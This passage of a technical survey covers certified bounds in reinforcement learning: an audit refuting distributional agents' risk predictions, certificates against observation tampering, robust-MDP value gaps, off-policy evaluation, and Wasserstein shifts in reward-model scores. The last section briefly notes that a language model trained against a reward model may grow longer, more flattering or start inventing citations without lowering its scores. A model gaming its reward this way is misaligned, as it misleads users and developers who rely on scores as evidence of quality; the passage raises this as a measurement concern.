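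Prasad ranked states by the agent's predicted excess and focused on the top 2%. The audit refuted a prediction if it exceeded the largest value consistent with the restarts at 95% confidence, after correcting for the number of tests. Depending on the game, it refuted 66–84% of the top predictions for QR-DQN, 57–95% for C51 and 40–79% for IQN, and it confirmed almost none. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet the agent still predicted a trade-off, with an excess of up to 0.44.

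A high refutation rate at the top of a ranking is partly due to sorting by size, which picks out the largest errors. A better test is to compare the real claims with claims of the same sizes placed at random. For QR-DQN, 79% of the real claims were refuted, and 81% would have been under random placement, so the agent's choice of where to report a large risk was no better than random.

Prasad tested whether the audit can detect real risks, using a small grid world that contains gambles of known size. The audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs, including faint ones, and the learned values had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. This also shows that the networks can learn risk when it is present. The MinAtar results are therefore mostly evidence of false alarms, and they don't show that an agent would overlook a large, real danger.

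False alarms matter if someone acts on them. Prasad took states where the restarts showed clearly which action had the better average over its worst 10% of returns, and counted how often each rule chose it:

| Game | QR-DQN's predicted tail | QR-DQN's predicted average | C51's predicted tail | C51's predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
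| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

QR-DQN's risk estimates helped in Breakout and hurt in Seaquest. Each figure comes from only 14 to 35 states, so the smaller differences mean little. The Seaquest result is more reliable. When Prasad used the worst 25% of returns instead, the probability of doing that badly by chance was 0.0008, which is still low after allowing for a few dozen comparisons.

The usual fixes didn't solve the problem. Training the agent to account for the tail still left 88–98% of the top claims refuted. Averaging five networks lowered the refutation rate in all three games but produced confirmed claims only in Breakout. Rescaling the claims to fit the truth worked in the grid world, but on MinAtar the claims passed the audit only because they had shrunk until they no longer described any real trade-off. More training didn't help, and agents with higher scores didn't make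 better claims.

The audit covers only three small games and one pretrained agent for each of two full Atari games. Those agents were trained without the random action repeats that the audit used, so Prasad does not count them as an independent replication. The method also requires a simulator that can restart from any moment, which a real robot doesn't have. Prasad calls the refuted claims "provably false", but the tests rely on bootstrap resampling, which is only approximate. DKW could provide a proof here because it requires independent samples, which restarts from a saved state supply. With 2,000 restarts per action, it would bound W1 to within 6.6% of the range of returns.

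### Reward when someone tampers with the observations

An agent can also lose reward because its sensors are wrong. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies a lower bound on the average total reward when an adversary alters the agent's observations. The agent adds random noise to every observation, as in Kumar's image classifiers. The adversary has a total budget ε for the episode.

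If the budget is a Euclidean length and the noise is Gaussian, Kumar's limit on total variation, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, also holds for whole episodes. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the probability of a total reward at or below any given level again changes by at most 0.197. If total rewards lie between 0 and 100, W1, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, is at most 19.7, and the average reward falls by at most the same amount.

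ReCePS gets tighter bounds by using other f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation and KL and depends only on ratios of probabilities. Suppose 95% of episodes earn 100 and the rest earn nothing. Total variation guarantees an average of at least 95 − 19.7 = 75.3. Gaussian noise also limits how much an adversary can raise the probability of a rare failure. A finer calculation shows that the failure rate rises from 5% to at most 12.6%, so the average is at least 87.4. Mu and colleagues find the worst case by convex optimization. They use 1,000 episodes to choose two parameters, then apply Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 new episodes to compute the bound at 99% confidence.

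In a pole-balancing task and the Atari game Freeway, the paper's bounds were tighter than those of an earlier method from 2021, especially for large budgets. With more noise, the two methods gave similar results. The approach also extends to an adversary that changes a limited number of the agent's actions. For budgets that add up absolute changes, the paper's formula for the total variation, 2Φ(ε/2σ² − 1), needs correcting because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no tampering. The formula 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 is valid for these budgets too.

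These certificates cover the noisy policy, which may earn less reward than the original. They assume that only the observations or actions change, so they no longer apply if the robot's brakes wear out.

### When the environment may be different

Robust decision processes allow for differences between the designer's model and the real environment, such as worn brakes. For every state and action, the designer estimates the distribution of the next state and assumes that the true distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the estimate. The robust value is the highest average return that a policy can guarantee for every choice of distributions from these balls. Optimizing for this value can lower the return in the real environment, because the agent also prepares for conditions that may never occur.

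Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision* *Problems*, prove that this price grows at most linearly with the radius. Write α for the discount factor, L_r for the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and L_P for the Lipschitz constant of the true environment, meaning how strongly the distribution of the next state reacts to a change in the current state or action. Their sum simplifies to

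$$0\le V_{\text{true}}-V_{\text{robust}}\le\frac{2L_r\,\varepsilon\,(1+\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)(1-\alpha L_P)},$$

where V_true is the best possible value in the true environment. A robust policy earns at least V_robust in any environment within the balls, so the formula also limits what a company loses by deploying it. If the estimate happens to be exactly right, the 2 disappears.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but its slope can be very large. In the paper's example, an agent bets on coin tosses with α = 0.45, L_r = 1 and L_P = 0, and the loss is at most 2.6ε. For α = 0.99 and L_P = 1, which is more typical of a physical system with long episodes, the general bound is about 40,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds 100, this bound is uninformative unless the radius ε is below 0.0025. The theorem also requires αL_P to be less than 1, which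 excludes systems where small differences grow quickly. Debes and Tuytelaars face the same trade-off when they learn the return together with its gradient. Their update contracts by a factor of γκ, where κ depends on how sharply the environment and policy react. If κ is large, the only remedy is to plan less far ahead.

As with certificates of accuracy, the radius has to be justified. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, choose it from data. They bound the average return of a new policy using only logs from an old one, as a hospital might before changing a treatment plan. Successive steps in a log depend on each other, so a bound for independent samples doesn't apply to the log as a whole. They therefore group the steps by state, because given the current state, each pair of action and next state is a fresh draw from the same distribution.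 They put a Wasserstein ball around the observed distribution of these pairs for each state, and use the lowest and highest returns within the balls as confidence bounds.

The method does not assume that episodes are independent, but it needs a finite number of states, all of which the old policy visits, and the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action. It suits a problem with a few hundred states better than one with camera images.

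### Scores from a learned reward model

Language models have no built-in reward, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. These scores are single numbers, so the DKW margin applies if the developer clips them to a fixed range and uses independent prompts. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the developer scores 10,000 responses from before a training run and 10,000 from after. If the measured distance is 0.20, the true distance is between 0.17 and 0.23 with 95% confidence.

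A positive distance between two reward distributions proves that the scores have shifted, but not that the responses are better. They may be more helpful, or they may just be longer and more flattering, if the reward model overrates those qualities. A distance of zero doesn't rule out worse responses either. If the reward model can't detect invented citations, a language model could start inventing them without any change in its scores.

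To connect scores with what people want, the developer needs human ratings on the same scale. Let e be the average absolute gap between a response's score and its human rating. Pairing each score with the rating of the same response gives a coupling, so by the triangle inequality

$$W_1(\text{old ratings},\text{new ratings})\;\le\;e_{\text{old}}+W_1(\text{old scores},\text{new scores})+e_{\text{new}}.$$

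The developer can measure the first two terms on the right without human ratings of the new responses, but the third, e_new, requires them. Training against a reward model tends to increase e_new because it favors responses with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake. Once the developer has human ratings of the new responses, they can compare the ratings directly.

No published work seems to measure how a reward model's scores shift in Wasserstein distance and prove a bound on the result. The nearest examples are the penalty that Na and colleagues use in language-model training, which compares distributions over words, and the drift signal in SAHOO, which compares embeddings of responses.
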